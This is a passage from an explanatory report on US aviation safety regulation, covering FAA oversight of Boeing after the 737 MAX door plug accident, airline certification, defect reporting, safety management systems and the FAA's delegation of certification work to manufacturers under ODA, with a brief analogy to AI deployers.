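The NTSB named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause. Between 2018 and 2023, the removal instruction came up in 16 compliance cases. Boeing disclosed nine and the FAA raised the other seven. The agency accepted Boeing's corrective action each time, and the problem recurred. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, but did not mention the instruction in any of them. Inspectors knew about its history, but the FAA's audit system was not designed to link repeated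 failures involving the same procedure. The agency also normally destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case.

The FAA decided how often to audit a factory using a risk score based on factors such as output, range of models and reliance on suppliers. By those measures, Boeing's three main assembly sites would always be in the highest category. The score could justify frequent audits, but inspectors couldn't use it to tell whether Renton was getting worse or which procedure to examine.

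Only five FAA inspectors were assigned to the 737 line when Boeing built the accident aircraft. NTSB board member Todd Inman criticized the agency for having too few inspectors to cover every shift. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the board, called the FAA the "absolute last barrier of defense", according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing*. Five people could not provide that defense by watching each aircraft, since Renton was producing at least 30 a month. The FAA could more realistically have noticed that the same procedure had failed for years, and it had the information to do so.

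The fault also went unnoticed when the aircraft received its airworthiness certificate. The FAA must have issued that certificate itself, because Boeing had no authority to issue them for the MAX between 2019 and September 2025, according to the FAA (2025). An independent inspector at the end of the line was little help once a wall panel covered the plug. When the FAA let Boeing issue some of the certificates again, it argued that its own inspectors would have more time to watch critical stages of assembly. The door plug case supports that argument, because anyone who looked at the right place on the evening of 19 September could have seen the empty bolt holes.

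The NTSB made 11 new recommendations to the FAA and eight to Boeing. It wanted the FAA to keep its old records and make sure its systems can find repeated faults. By the time the report came out, Boeing had revised the removal instruction and allowed only specially trained staff to start a removal. New members of the door team must now perform each listed task ten times under supervision.

Boeing and Spirit also redesigned the plug. The new version has a second set of devices to hold it down if the bolts are missing, and workers can't fit the wall panel until these are engaged. Removed bolts hang from lanyards, which makes it easy to see that they are out. The approved design met the rules and the mistake happened in the factory, but changing the design may be the most dependable remedy because it doesn't rely on anyone filling in a form.

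### Limiting how many aircraft a factory may build

In January 2024, the FAA halted any expansion of 737 MAX production, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. In practice, this capped output at 38 aircraft a month. The FAA could have suspended Boeing's production certificate instead, but that would have stopped work on aircraft with no known fault. The agency also said it would not approve additional MAX production lines until it was satisfied with Boeing's quality control.

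A cap like this makes sense only for a production approval. The number of aircraft built doesn't change how safe their design is, and an airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. But production speed can affect quality, because a faster line needs more new workers and more parts from suppliers, and leaves less time to finish a job before the aircraft moves on.

The cap also put commercial pressure on Boeing. By June 2026, the company had 4,870 unfilled orders for the MAX, according to Corry (2026), in *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate*. Building them all would take almost 11 years at 38 a month, compared with less than nine at 47. The cap also affects airlines, which wait longer for aircraft even if they had nothing to do with the problem.

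To judge whether the factory was ready to speed up, Boeing and the FAA refined six indicators that the company already tracked:

- the share of employees who are proficient in their work
- hours spent correcting faults that arrive from suppliers and Boeing's own parts factories
- shortages of parts
- total hours of rework on each aircraft in final assembly
- jobs still unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory
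- the average number of faults that get past each item of inspection paperwork

Each indicator has criteria that trigger corrective action, but the NTSB's account does not give their values, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria are. Boeing also began holding each 737 in position on the line until workers had completed certain jobs, unless it had assessed the risk and planned how to manage it.

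The FAA first raised the limit in October 2025, to 42 aircraft a month, after its inspectors had reviewed the production lines. By June 2026, Boeing was building between 42 and 47 a month. According to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, said in October 2026 that rework in final assembly had improved by 40% since the start of 2025, but that proving the factory could perform at 47 a month was taking longer than expected. The rates of 42 to 47 are Boeing's own and may be lower than the FAA would permit. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the delay at 47 to slow wing production, so it seems to have come from inside the company.

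It is hard to say how much the cap itself improved safety. Boeing was building about 30 to 38 aircraft a month before the accident, so the cap held output near the top of the range in which the four bolts had gone missing. It kept the problem from growing while inspections, training and simpler instructions fixed it. It also gave Boeing a strong reason to make those changes, which years of accepted corrective actions had not done.

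The indicators depend largely on the factory's own records, which can be incomplete. A company that can build more aircraft when its rework hours fall has some reason to record fewer of those hours, and the door plug accident began with work that nobody wrote down. The FAA therefore needs inspectors on the factory floor to check the figures against what workers are doing.

Boeing now plans to reach 52 a month in the second half of 2027, about its rate before the MAX crashes. Ortberg said this would require stable supplies of wings and fuselages and a certified, working line at Everett.

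## How airlines are approved and flying experience is fed back

To get an operator certificate, an airline has to show that it can train crews, maintain aircraft and plan flights safely. Airlines are also first to see most faults that design reviews miss, so regulators need them to report what they find. The nearest counterpart to an airline in AI is the deployer.

### From application to the first passenger

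Part 119 of the federal aviation regulations sets the conditions for holding an operator certificate, and Part 121 contains most of the rules for running a large airline. Under the eCFR's *Part 119*, a company must apply at least 90 days before it plans to start flying, and may not advertise flights until the FAA authorizes them. It also needs economic authority from the Department of Transportation.

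The FAA's *Introduction to Certification* divides the process into five phases: preparation, formal application, design assessment, performance assessment and issue of the certificate. "Design" here means the design of the airline's own procedures. Inspectors check the applicant's manuals against long lists of questions. The FAA's *Completing the Certification Process* explains that they look for procedures that can manage hazards, since expecting an absence of hazards would be impractical. Reading manuals is a good way to find missing procedures, but it can't show whether staff will follow the existing ones.

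In the performance assessment, the airline audits itself, and inspectors check that its aircraft match their approved design. Staff then work through imaginary scenarios with the inspectors and, where the rules require it, demonstrate an evacuation or a landing on water.

The last step is the proving flights, in which the company operates as an airline without paying passengers. The eCFR's *§ 121.163 Aircraft proving tests* normally requires at least 100 hours for a type that is new to airline service, including 10 at night. For other types, an airline normally flies 50 hours for each kind of operation, so a company planning both scheduled domestic flights and charters would need 100. Another 50 hours may be required if a different type of engine or some other alteration materially changes the aircraft.

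Fifty hours is about six days' flying for an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, so rare problems will mostly appear later. The FAA says that at this stage its inspectors used to concentrate on what was going wrong and now focus on what works well. Their approach assumes that a well-designed system should perform as intended, which is an odd assumption to make when testing whether the system works.

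The airline must also employ five full-time managers or their equivalents: directors of safety, operations and maintenance, a chief pilot and a chief inspector. If one of them leaves, it must tell the FAA within 10 days, according to the eCFR's *§ 119.65 Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121*. A director of operations needs an airline transport pilot certificate and at least three years' recent experience in charge of comparable operations, according to the Allied Pilots Association, a pilots' union. The FAA checks candidates' experience using their résumés and references, according to its *Required Management Personnel Qualification Summary Forms and Quality Audit Forms*. The FAA can refuse to certify an airline if a proposed manager contributed to another airline losing its certificate, which makes it harder to close a bad airline and reopen it under a new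 name.

### What the operations specifications control

The certificate contains little more than the airline's name, base and certificate number. The detailed permissions are in the operations specifications. Under the eCFR's *§ 119.49 Contents of operations specifications*, a scheduled airline's specifications must list each airport the airline will use and identify each aircraft by registration and serial number. The airline may not use any other airports or aircraft. The specifications also set out permitted routes, limits on the time between inspections, the method of controlling weight and balance, and any exemptions from the rules.

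Most of this is legally separate from the certificate, so the FAA can change one permission without changing the rest. For example, it could stop an airline from using a particular airport without grounding its whole fleet. The FAA normally gives the airline at least seven days to respond to a proposed change and at least 30 days' notice before a final one takes effect. In an emergency, the change takes effect on the day the airline receives it.

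### What airlines take from the manufacturer

Airlines build on earlier work when they learn how to fly and maintain a new type. During the design review, a group of FAA specialists called the Flight Standardization Board works out what training pilots will need. The manufacturer proposes a training course, selected pilots take it, and the board then tests them. The results go into a public report, which FAA inspectors use when they approve each airline's training programme.

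For a new version of an existing aircraft, the board also decides how much extra training a pilot needs to move between versions. The FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025) sets out five levels of this training, from A to E. The 737 examples below come from a 2026 draft of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report*.

| Level | How pilots learn the difference | Example on the 737 |
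|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or a manual revision | The MAX-10's landing gear |
| B | Slides, video, a class or a computer course | Warnings that the aircraft may overrun the runway |
| C | Interactive lessons or a trainer for one system | Data-link messages with air traffic control |
| D | A training device or basic simulator that reproduces manoeuvres | New flat-panel displays in the older 737-300 |
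| E | A high-grade simulator or the aircraft itself | Moving from the 737 Next Generation to the MAX |

A manufacturer has a reason to propose a low training level, because a new version is easier to sell if customers' pilots need only a short computer course. The board can raise the level if pilots fail its tests. Under the current guidance, versions of one design get the same type rating if Level D training or less is enough. Moving from the 737 Next Generation to the MAX now requires special training at Level E, but all 737s still share a single type rating.

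After the MAX crashes, Congress required these evaluations to include airline pilots of varying experience from American and foreign carriers, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. When the board evaluated the MAX-10 in May and June 2026, it used six pilots licensed in the United States, Canada and Ireland, plus two from the FAA. Their experience ranged from 2,600 to 35,000 hours, far more than the few hundred that a newly hired co-pilot outside the United States may have.

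The board can revise its requirements after an aircraft enters service. Its review of the MAX also led to extra simulator training for pilots of the older Next Generation, because the two aircraft have similar warning, air-data and stabilizer systems, according to the FAA's November 2020 notice *N 8900.569*. Pilots of both must now practise at least once every 36 months for a runaway stabilizer, in which the horizontal tail keeps moving when it shouldn't.

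Maintenance also starts from the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer, airlines and regulators work together to set the minimum schedule of inspections for a new type, according to the FAA's *Maintenance Review Boards, Maintenance Type Boards* (2024). The FAA must approve the schedule before the first delivery, and each airline then builds its own programme from it.

Some of these inspections must happen on time for the calculations in the design approval to hold. The backup valve in the earlier example needs a check every 100 hours. If an airline waited 300 hours, the chance that the valve had already failed could reach three in 1,000, and the catastrophe it guards against could become three times as likely as the limit allows. Airlines may not delete such safety checks from their programmes.

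A minimum equipment list specifies which of an aircraft's equipment may be broken at takeoff, and for how long. For instance, an aircraft that will stay out of icing conditions can fly without working de-icing equipment. The airline adapts a master list for the aircraft type to its own operations, according to the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023). Once the FAA has approved the airline's list, the list counts as an approved change to the aircraft's design. Anything that affects airworthiness and isn't on the list has to work.

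Since January 2026, manufacturers have been able to administer and publish the master list themselves. The FAA's *Original Equipment Manufacturer (OEM) Managed Flight Operations Evaluation Board (FOEB)* (2026) reports that airlines now get the lists sooner. The FAA still approves each list and can publish its own revision if a manufacturer doesn't act on a request.

### How faults and mistakes get reported

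Section 121.703 of the regulations requires airlines to report certain failures to the FAA, including fires, engine shutdowns in flight, brake failures and serious cracks or corrosion. They must also report any other defect they think has endangered or may endanger an aircraft. They have 96 hours after the end of each daily reporting period to submit that day's reports. The FAA (2024) proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours for companies that manage jointly owned private aircraft.

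Manufacturers have a separate reporting duty under section 21.3. A company that holds a type or production certificate must tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect in its product has caused one of a list of serious events, such as a flight-control malfunction or the loss of more than one hydraulic system. Because the 24 hours start when the company makes that determination, a manufacturer that investigates slowly can report much more than a day after the event without missing the deadline.

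Equipment reports reveal little about human mistakes, which crews may have good reason to hide. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use these reports to punish the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Ouyang's *Stratospheric safety standards* calls this kind of protection "limited immunity". Many airlines run a similar programme in which the company, the FAA and usually a union review the reports together.

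Flight-data monitoring can find problems that nobody reports. The airline downloads data from its aircraft after routine flights, and software flags events such as hard landings and approaches flown too fast. Fifty fast approaches at the same airport suggest a problem with the procedure rather than one pilot's mistake. The EU requires this monitoring for aeroplanes above 27 tonnes. In the United States it is voluntary, and the FAA promises not to use the data for enforcement except for crimes or deliberate acts.

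These promises let some violations go unpunished, but that seems justified, because without the promises the regulator would lose the reports and probably catch few of the mistakes anyway. It also helps that the NTSB investigates accidents, and not the FAA alone, because witnesses can explain what went wrong to people who have no power to fine them.

### How a directive fixes a whole fleet

Manufacturers often recommend repairs in service bulletins, but these are generally only advice until a regulator makes them compulsory. The FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It normally publishes a proposal and invites comments before setting a deadline for compliance, but it can skip the comments in urgent cases. The directive binds whoever operates the aircraft, and each flight that doesn't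 comply is a separate violation.

The whole process can be fast. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where ambulances took injured passengers to hospital. Airbus identified a flight-control computer as a possible cause and concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt its data when it ran a recent version of the software.

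On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to act, and EASA, which oversees the A320's design, issued an emergency directive. EASA warned that an uncommanded movement of the elevator, the control surface that raises and lowers the nose, could in the worst case overload the aircraft's structure. Once the directive took effect, airlines could not carry passengers on an affected aircraft until they had modified or replaced the computer. The FAA issued its own directive for aircraft on the US register.

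About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most needed only the previous version of the software, which took a few hours to load, while some older ones needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus had fewer than 100 left to modify.

Fixing almost the whole fleet took a weekend, but finding the cause had taken four weeks, and the affected aircraft kept carrying passengers during that time. The repair was quick partly because airlines could go back to an older version. Without that option, a fault can take years to correct, and regulators meanwhile have to rely on temporary limits or extra inspections.

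### Safety management systems

Directives and defect reports deal mostly with problems that have already occurred. Part 5 of the regulations requires large airlines to have a safety management system for finding hazards before they cause problems. The system has four parts: a safety policy with a named executive responsible for it, a process for assessing risks, monitoring of whether the safeguards work, and staff training and communication.

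Suppose an airline wants to fly to a short runway surrounded by mountains. Its managers would list what could go wrong, judge how likely and how serious each outcome is, and decide which precautions would make the risk acceptable, perhaps simulator training for that runway and a ban on night landings. Once flights began, they would use crew reports and flight data to check whether the precautions were working. If many approaches were still too fast, they would have to reassess the risk.

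The FAA has required safety management systems at large airlines since 2018. In April 2024 it extended the requirement to charter and commuter operators, and to companies that hold both the type certificate and the production certificate for the same product. That made Boeing's voluntary system compulsory. Before the door plug accident, a working system should have prompted Boeing to assess the risk of losing so many experienced workers. But Part 5, the FAA rule that requires these systems, mainly prescribes a process, and a company can complete every step and still misjudge how serious a hazard is.

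### Hidden hazards and uneven oversight

An airline can manage only the hazards it knows about. It rarely has the engineering data to test a manufacturer's assumptions, and its training, maintenance and equipment lists start from what the manufacturer disclosed. Before the first MAX crash, airlines could not prepare their pilots for an MCAS failure because the pilots' manuals did not explain the system. The 2024 rule requires a company that identifies a hazard to notify others it works with if they could help address it. This should make it harder to hide a known problem, but it doesn't help when the manufacturer hasn't recognized the hazard.

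Operator approval also depends on the country that grants it. Airlines flying the same aircraft type may have regulators with hundreds of trained inspectors or very few. The FAA therefore assesses whether other countries' authorities meet ICAO's standards. It lowered Malaysia's rating in November 2019 and restored it in October 2022. Malaysia's authorities had been responsible for approving the first airline to fly the MAX. While the lower rating was in effect, Malaysian airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but not add new ones.

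The EU instead publishes a list of airlines banned from its airspace, which can include every airline from a country with weak oversight. It banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007 and cleared the last of them in 2018. Both methods put pressure on governments by limiting where their airlines can fly abroad, so they have much less effect on airlines that only fly domestically.

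## How the FAA delegates its work to manufacturers

Large manufacturers such as Boeing do much of the FAA's checking of their own aircraft under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA).

### From insurers' inspectors to company units

Private inspectors certified American aircraft before the federal government did. In the early 1920s insurers were paying for crashes by stunt pilots, so their association asked Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organization, to register pilots, write manufacturing standards and certify finished aircraft. The laboratory employed 33 inspectors for this between 1921 and 1925, according to *A Lesson For Boeing & the FAA* (Negroni, 2019). The arrangement ended as people realized that aviation would cross borders and need public infrastructure, and wanted the government to take charge.

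The government took charge but kept using private inspectors, a practice that existed by 1927, according to the FAA (2005). In the 1940s the FAA's predecessor began appointing designees, private individuals who act for the agency. They included engineers who approved technical data, inspectors who worked in factories, and examiners who tested pilots. According to *All DERs to ODA, good for FAA surveillance, BUT???*, an article by the consultancy JDA Solutions, an engineering designee might work with the same FAA engineers for years and could finish in weeks what might take the agency months.

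In the 1950s the aircraft industry grew faster than the agency, which began delegating to whole organizations, starting with manufacturers of small aeroplanes, engines and propellers. In the 1960s the agency let repair stations and airlines approve modifications to aircraft, and in 1978 it let them use their own data for major repairs without the agency's approval. In the 1980s it allowed organizations to issue airworthiness certificates.

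By 2005 companies held 189 authorizations under four programmes. The FAA replaced all four programmes with Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which it could supervise under one set of procedures. The FAA began accepting ODA applications in November 2006 and closed the old programmes three years later.

Many manufacturers supported the new rule, while two unions, the Professional Airways Systems Specialists and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, opposed it. Some opponents said the FAA should hire more inspectors instead. One warned that supervising a company's system would mean less technical scrutiny and, in time, less safety. The FAA disagreed, arguing that its staff would have more time for critical work. It considered no alternative to the rule because it had based the proposal on the recommendations of an advisory committee that included manufacturers.

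### The legal basis

The FAA's power to delegate comes from section 44702(d) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which derives from the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. It allows the FAA to delegate the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, and issuance of the certificate itself, to "a qualified private person" or that person's employee. The agency can withdraw a delegation at any time, for any reason it considers appropriate. Anyone affected by a designee's decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it, and the agency must change a decision that it finds unreasonable or unwarranted.

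An ODA is therefore not a certificate, and its holder can't appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board if the FAA suspends the authorization. This should make it easier for the agency to act on suspicion, before it has enough evidence to win a case.

Under federal regulations, designees are "representatives of the Administrator", who heads the FAA. While performing a delegated task, a designee is legally distinct from the employer and must follow the FAA's policies. On this basis, the FAA said in 2005 that ODA "does not introduce any type of self-certification". That is correct as a description of the law, but in practice one group of company engineers shows that a design complies, another group finds that it does, and the company pays both.

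The law sets few fixed limits on what the FAA may delegate. One commenter on the 2005 rule asked for a list of functions that only the government could perform, but the agency refused to include it. Most of the limits are in FAA orders, which the agency can revise without changing the regulations. In 2020, however, Congress restricted delegation for flight-critical features until the FAA has checked the assumptions about pilots.

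### How an ODA works

The rules are in Part 183 of the federal aviation regulations. The eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* requires an applicant to have enough staff and facilities, and experience with both FAA procedures and the work it wants to do. The organization itself must have this experience. A new company of veteran engineers doesn't qualify, because the FAA wants evidence that they have worked together and with the agency. Even a qualified company has no right to an ODA, since the FAA must also see a need to delegate the work.

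The applicant then writes a procedures manual, which the FAA must approve before it grants the authorization. The manual lists the functions the company may perform and explains how it will perform them. It also covers training, records, internal audits and the correction of mistakes. The company may make minor changes if the manual describes them in advance, but the FAA must approve any others.

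The company that receives the authorization is called the ODA holder. Its ODA unit is a group of at least two people who do the delegated work. At least one must be an ODA administrator, who runs the unit and deals with the FAA. The others, called unit members, may be engineers, test pilots or inspectors, depending on what the unit does. The holder must give them enough authority to do the work and protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

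The holder selects the unit members. Under the system the FAA described in 2005, the company sent the agency a candidate's name before fully evaluating the candidate itself, so that the agency could object. The FAA would review the company's choices until it was satisfied that the company could pick qualified people, and it expected that experienced holders might eventually choose without review. Boeing and Piper, a maker of light aircraft, thought that reviewing individuals at all contradicted the idea of supervising the company's system. The FAA has since strengthened its role in approving unit members.

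For each project, the FAA decides which findings to delegate and which to retain. Suppose a manufacturer wants to add new seats and a new flight-control function to an existing airliner. The manufacturer's unit could make the findings on the seats' strength and fire resistance, because the tests are well established. The FAA might retain the safety assessment of the flight-control function. The agency also keeps decisions about special conditions and exemptions.

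A unit member can't issue an approval until the FAA has made all the findings it reserved for itself. This safeguard depends on the FAA reserving the right findings. The FAA makes many of these choices early in a project, when it relies heavily on the manufacturer's description of the design. If that description makes a new function sound routine, the FAA may delegate the finding that most needs its attention.

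The kind of ODA determines what a unit may sign. The table shows the eight types in the FAA's *Types of Organizational Designation Authorizations*.

| Type of ODA | Who can apply | What the unit can do |
|---|---|---|
| Type certification | Type certificate holders | Make findings on designs and issue airworthiness certificates |
| Supplemental type certification | Mainly repair stations, operators and manufacturers; some consultants | Approve modifications to existing designs and issue related airworthiness certificates |
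| Production certification | Production certificate holders, or applicants for both a type and a production certificate | Issue airworthiness certificates, check conformity and approve minor changes to the quality manual |
| Parts manufacturer approval | Companies that already have this approval | Add to an existing approval to make parts |
| Technical standard order | Makers of equipment that the FAA has approved under one of its technical standards | Check equipment and test set-ups, and issue airworthiness approvals |
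| Major repair, alteration and airworthiness | Repair stations and operators; consultants for engineering only | Approve data for major repairs and alterations, and issue airworthiness certificates |
| Air operator | Organizations experienced in the work | Do some of the certification work for helicopters that carry external loads, and approve some inspection programmes |
| Airmen certification | Certain airlines, charter operators, schools and repair stations | Test pilots and other aviation workers |

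A unit with a type certification ODA can't issue an original or amended type certificate, but a unit with a supplemental type certification ODA can issue the design approval for a modification. Modifications can also make an aircraft unsafe, so the FAA reduces the risk by giving this power only to organizations that have already obtained supplemental type certificates from it.

### How the FAA supervises a unit

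Each holder has an FAA organization management team, which approves its procedures and reviews its work. The team can also restrict what the unit does if its staff lack the necessary experience, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by the law firm Adams and Reese. The FAA can inspect the holder's facilities, products and records at any time and for any reason. The holder must also audit its own unit and keep the audit records for five years. It has 48 hours to report a change that could affect its ability to meet the requirements.

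The FAA used to inspect each ODA holder every two years and complete a supervision record annually. In October 2025 it issued an order replacing these with checks throughout the year. The FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025) explains that the FAA team sets a surveillance period of one to four years, depending on the holder's performance and the complexity of its authorization. The FAA divides the holder's system into eight parts, including training, records and internal audits, and checks the riskier parts more often.

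The FAA decides how closely to watch each delegated function by combining the severity of a possible mistake with its likelihood. It estimates likelihood from the number of corrective actions the company has not completed, giving more weight to those involving systemic problems. This method is practical, but the FAA could overlook a company that keeps closing corrective actions without fixing the cause, as Boeing did before the door plug accident with its instruction for removing parts.

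An ODA expires, and the company that holds it cannot transfer it. General Electric, Gulfstream and Boeing wanted authorizations without a time limit. The FAA kept the limit so that it would periodically review each company's performance and check whether the company still had enough work to need an ODA.

The FAA also scores the programme each year. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Webinar* (2025) reports that scores for 2024 fell and findings of non-compliance rose. The agency had changed its rating scale, which may explain part of the drop in scores but is less likely to explain the rise in non-compliance.

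### Who unit members answer to

Designees worked for manufacturers long before 2005, so the conflict between their employer's interests and the FAA's existed before ODA. ODA changed who chose them and who managed their work. Previously, the FAA appointed each individual designee and renewed the appointment itself. Under ODA, the company holds the authorization, appoints the unit members and periodically assesses them. The FAA stated in the 2005 rule that these members "are not considered appointed by the FAA".

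An individual designee with doubts about a design could take them to the FAA engineer who supervised the appointment, while a unit member normally goes through the company's ODA administrator, who also works for the manufacturer. The unit system lets the FAA deal with one organization instead of hundreds of engineers, but the FAA also talks less with the people who know the design best and so might miss an early sign of a problem.

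In November 2023 the FAA still had many individual designees, including 847 designated pilot examiners and 1,169 evaluators at training centres, according to its *ODA Webinar* (2023). But under the 2025 order, the FAA expects a company that obtains an ODA to use individual designees much less for the same work. The FAA considers it more efficient to manage organizations than individuals, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), an aviation trade association article. The order also introduced the airmen certification ODA, which now lets a company's own unit test pilots.

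### Europe's design organisation approval

EASA also uses company engineers, but on a different legal basis. A company that wants a European type certificate for an airliner must normally hold a design organisation approval. To get one, it must show EASA that it has a reliable system for controlling and checking its design work. Engineers who did not produce a piece of work must verify that it complies with the rules.

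EASA approves the company itself, which acts in its own name rather than as the regulator's agent. When a verification engineer signs a document, the company is declaring that its design complies. EASA then decides how much of the evidence to check itself, based on whether the feature is new or complex, how serious a mistake could be and how well the company has performed. EASA issues the type certificate, but the company's approval lets it authorize minor design changes and repairs.

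The European arrangement makes it clearer whose judgement a signature represents. An American unit member can sign a finding that legally counts as the FAA's even though no FAA employee has looked at the work, whereas in Europe the same signature would be the company's. The practical difference is smaller than the legal one, because both regulators accept a great deal of company work without repeating it. The European engineer who verifies a design also works for a company with a delivery schedule, so approving it in the company's name doesn't remove the divided loyalty.

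The European approval also gives the company more legal protection. EASA has to justify withdrawing it, and the company can appeal, whereas the FAA can end a delegation at its own discretion. The American system therefore lets the regulator act faster in principle when it loses trust in a company, but a regulator that has no staff to take over the work will hesitate to use this power.

Congress allowed for something similar in 2003, when it added "design organization certificates" to the approvals that the FAA may issue, starting in December 2010. The FAA explained that holders would have much the same privileges as delegated organizations, but under a certificate instead of a delegation. Boeing still works under an ODA, however.

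### The case for delegation

The manufacturer's engineers know more about a new aircraft than anyone else. They have worked on it for years, have access to all the test data and can ask the designers about anything unclear. An FAA engineer who joined the project halfway through would have to learn much of what they know from them. Delegation uses that knowledge and lets the FAA concentrate on the parts of the design where an outside opinion is most valuable.

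The agency would also need far more people to do the work itself. After the MAX crashes, its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told Congress that taking back the delegated work would require 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion, according to Negroni. Elwell was defending the agency's practice, so the estimate may be high, but even half of it would be a large expansion. Specialized engineers are also scarce, so a larger budget alone would not supply thousands of them.

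In July 2025, 74 organizations had an active ODA and one was suspended. Boeing alone had about 1,000 employees in ODA roles in early 2024, according to AVweb's *Report Raps Boeing Internal Safety Oversight*. In January 2025 the FAA had around 53 safety inspectors for Boeing's main factories and the Spirit AeroSystems plant in Wichita, according to The Air Current's *FAA close to reaching safety inspector target at Boeing facilities*. This was more than double the earlier number. The two staffing figures aren't directly comparable, because other FAA staff supervise engineering work, but they show how little of Boeing's work the agency could check on its own.

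Delegation also saves time. A unit can schedule an inspection when the aircraft is ready, while the FAA has to fit it in among other companies' projects. In 2005 the agency estimated that ODA would save the industry $24.9 million over ten years, after discounting future savings, at a cost of $12.3 million. It also expected ODA to be safer than the old programmes but didn't quantify the improvement, so the estimate supports the claim of lower costs much more than the claim of better safety.

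Supporters also point to the safety record. Christopher Hart, who led an international review of the MAX's certification, told Negroni that the process needed to improve. But he did not accept that a system was broken if it had played a major role in two decades of exemplary safety. This is a reasonable defence of delegation in general, since designees did much of the certification work in those years. It is a weaker defence of ODA, because the FAA had approved the designs of most aircraft flying then before ODA began.

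Manufacturers also have strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* reports that some analysts consider aviation well suited to delegation because investigators usually find the cause of a crash and the company responsible pays for it. But the prospect of huge losses didn't prevent the MAX crashes, and a manager under pressure may give more weight to a deadline next month than to a crash that might never happen.

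### The case against delegation

A unit member's salary and promotion depend on a company that wants the aircraft approved quickly. An engineer named Kucera told the Senate Commerce Committee about having to carry out conformity tests on General Electric engines for the FAA while also preparing the same engines to pass. The regulations forbid such conflicting duties, but someone has to notice the conflict and be willing to report it.

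Company managers can also pressure unit members. The FAA proposed a $1.07 million penalty against Boeing, alleging that employees in two ODA units reported to unapproved managers between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that the company pressured or interfered with unit members in 2018 and 2019, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. An FAA expert panel later found that some of Boeing's unit members doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

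It is hard to know how common interference is. By November 2023 an FAA team had reviewed 18 reports of alleged interference and decided that the vast majority described something else, such as poor communication or confusion about roles. This suggests that serious cases may be rare among those reported, but the review couldn't count unit members who kept quiet, and engineers who fear retaliation are the least likely to file a report.

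Delegation can also leave the FAA without the skills to supervise the work manufacturers do for it. Engineers learn to judge safety assessments partly by working through many of them, and FAA engineers get less practice when company staff do most of that work. According to Brookings, the FAA struggles to recruit and keep good engineers because manufacturers pay more. Some FAA managers may hope for a job in industry, which could make them reluctant to oppose a company. If FAA engineers no longer understand a system well, they may find it easier to delegate the next one, and the agency loses more experience.

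The Congressional Research Service's December 2024 report, *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*, still listed recruiting, training and keeping inspectors among the FAA's difficulties. More money would help the FAA raise pay and hire more people. It would do less to restore practical experience, which new engineers can gain only if the FAA keeps enough interesting work in-house.

Sandy Murdock, a former deputy head of the FAA, suggested a return to something like the 1920s arrangement. Manufacturers would pay independent laboratories to check new designs, and the FAA would not need to match Boeing's expertise. Such laboratories already test products from batteries to tyres. Their engineers would not depend on Boeing for promotion, which is an advantage over an ODA unit. But a laboratory that Boeing could choose and replace would still have a reason to please it, so the FAA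 would have to assign the laboratories itself. It would also still need engineers who could tell good work from bad.

### Audits before the crashes

Auditors had been warning about weak supervision of designees since before ODA began. In October 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the FAA monitored its 13,400 designees inadequately and inconsistently. The auditors blamed incomplete databases and heavy workloads, according to AVweb's *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Program*. They did not find systematic safety problems, but incomplete databases would also make such problems harder to detect.

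In June 2011 the Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended closer monitoring of ODA staff and better training for the FAA engineers who supervised them. By 2013, people outside the FAA were performing more than 90% of certification tasks, according to a government report that Brookings cites. Delegating this much need not be dangerous if the FAA keeps the right tasks and has enough people to supervise the rest.

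*FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*, a 2015 report by the inspector general, concluded that the agency had no comprehensive way to work out how many staff it needed to oversee ODA holders. Without such an estimate, the FAA could not tell which offices were short of staff, or show Congress how much more supervision would be needed if delegation grew.

Some of the warnings were about Boeing. *Aircraft Certification “Transformation”*, a 2017 report containing union comments on an FAA reorganization, has an appendix on deficiencies in the oversight of Boeing's ODA. After the crashes, Almond argued in *After the Max* that earlier investigations had already shown that the FAA's supervision of designees fell short of American obligations under international law. Almond wanted more supervision, better training for FAA engineers and tougher enforcement.

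Congress expanded the FAA's authority to delegate in a law that took effect on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash of a 737 MAX.

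## What went wrong in certifying the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX 8s crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. In 2016, a Boeing engineer acting for the FAA had raised concerns about both the sensor and the software's repeated activation, but the FAA did not hear of them.

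### What MCAS did

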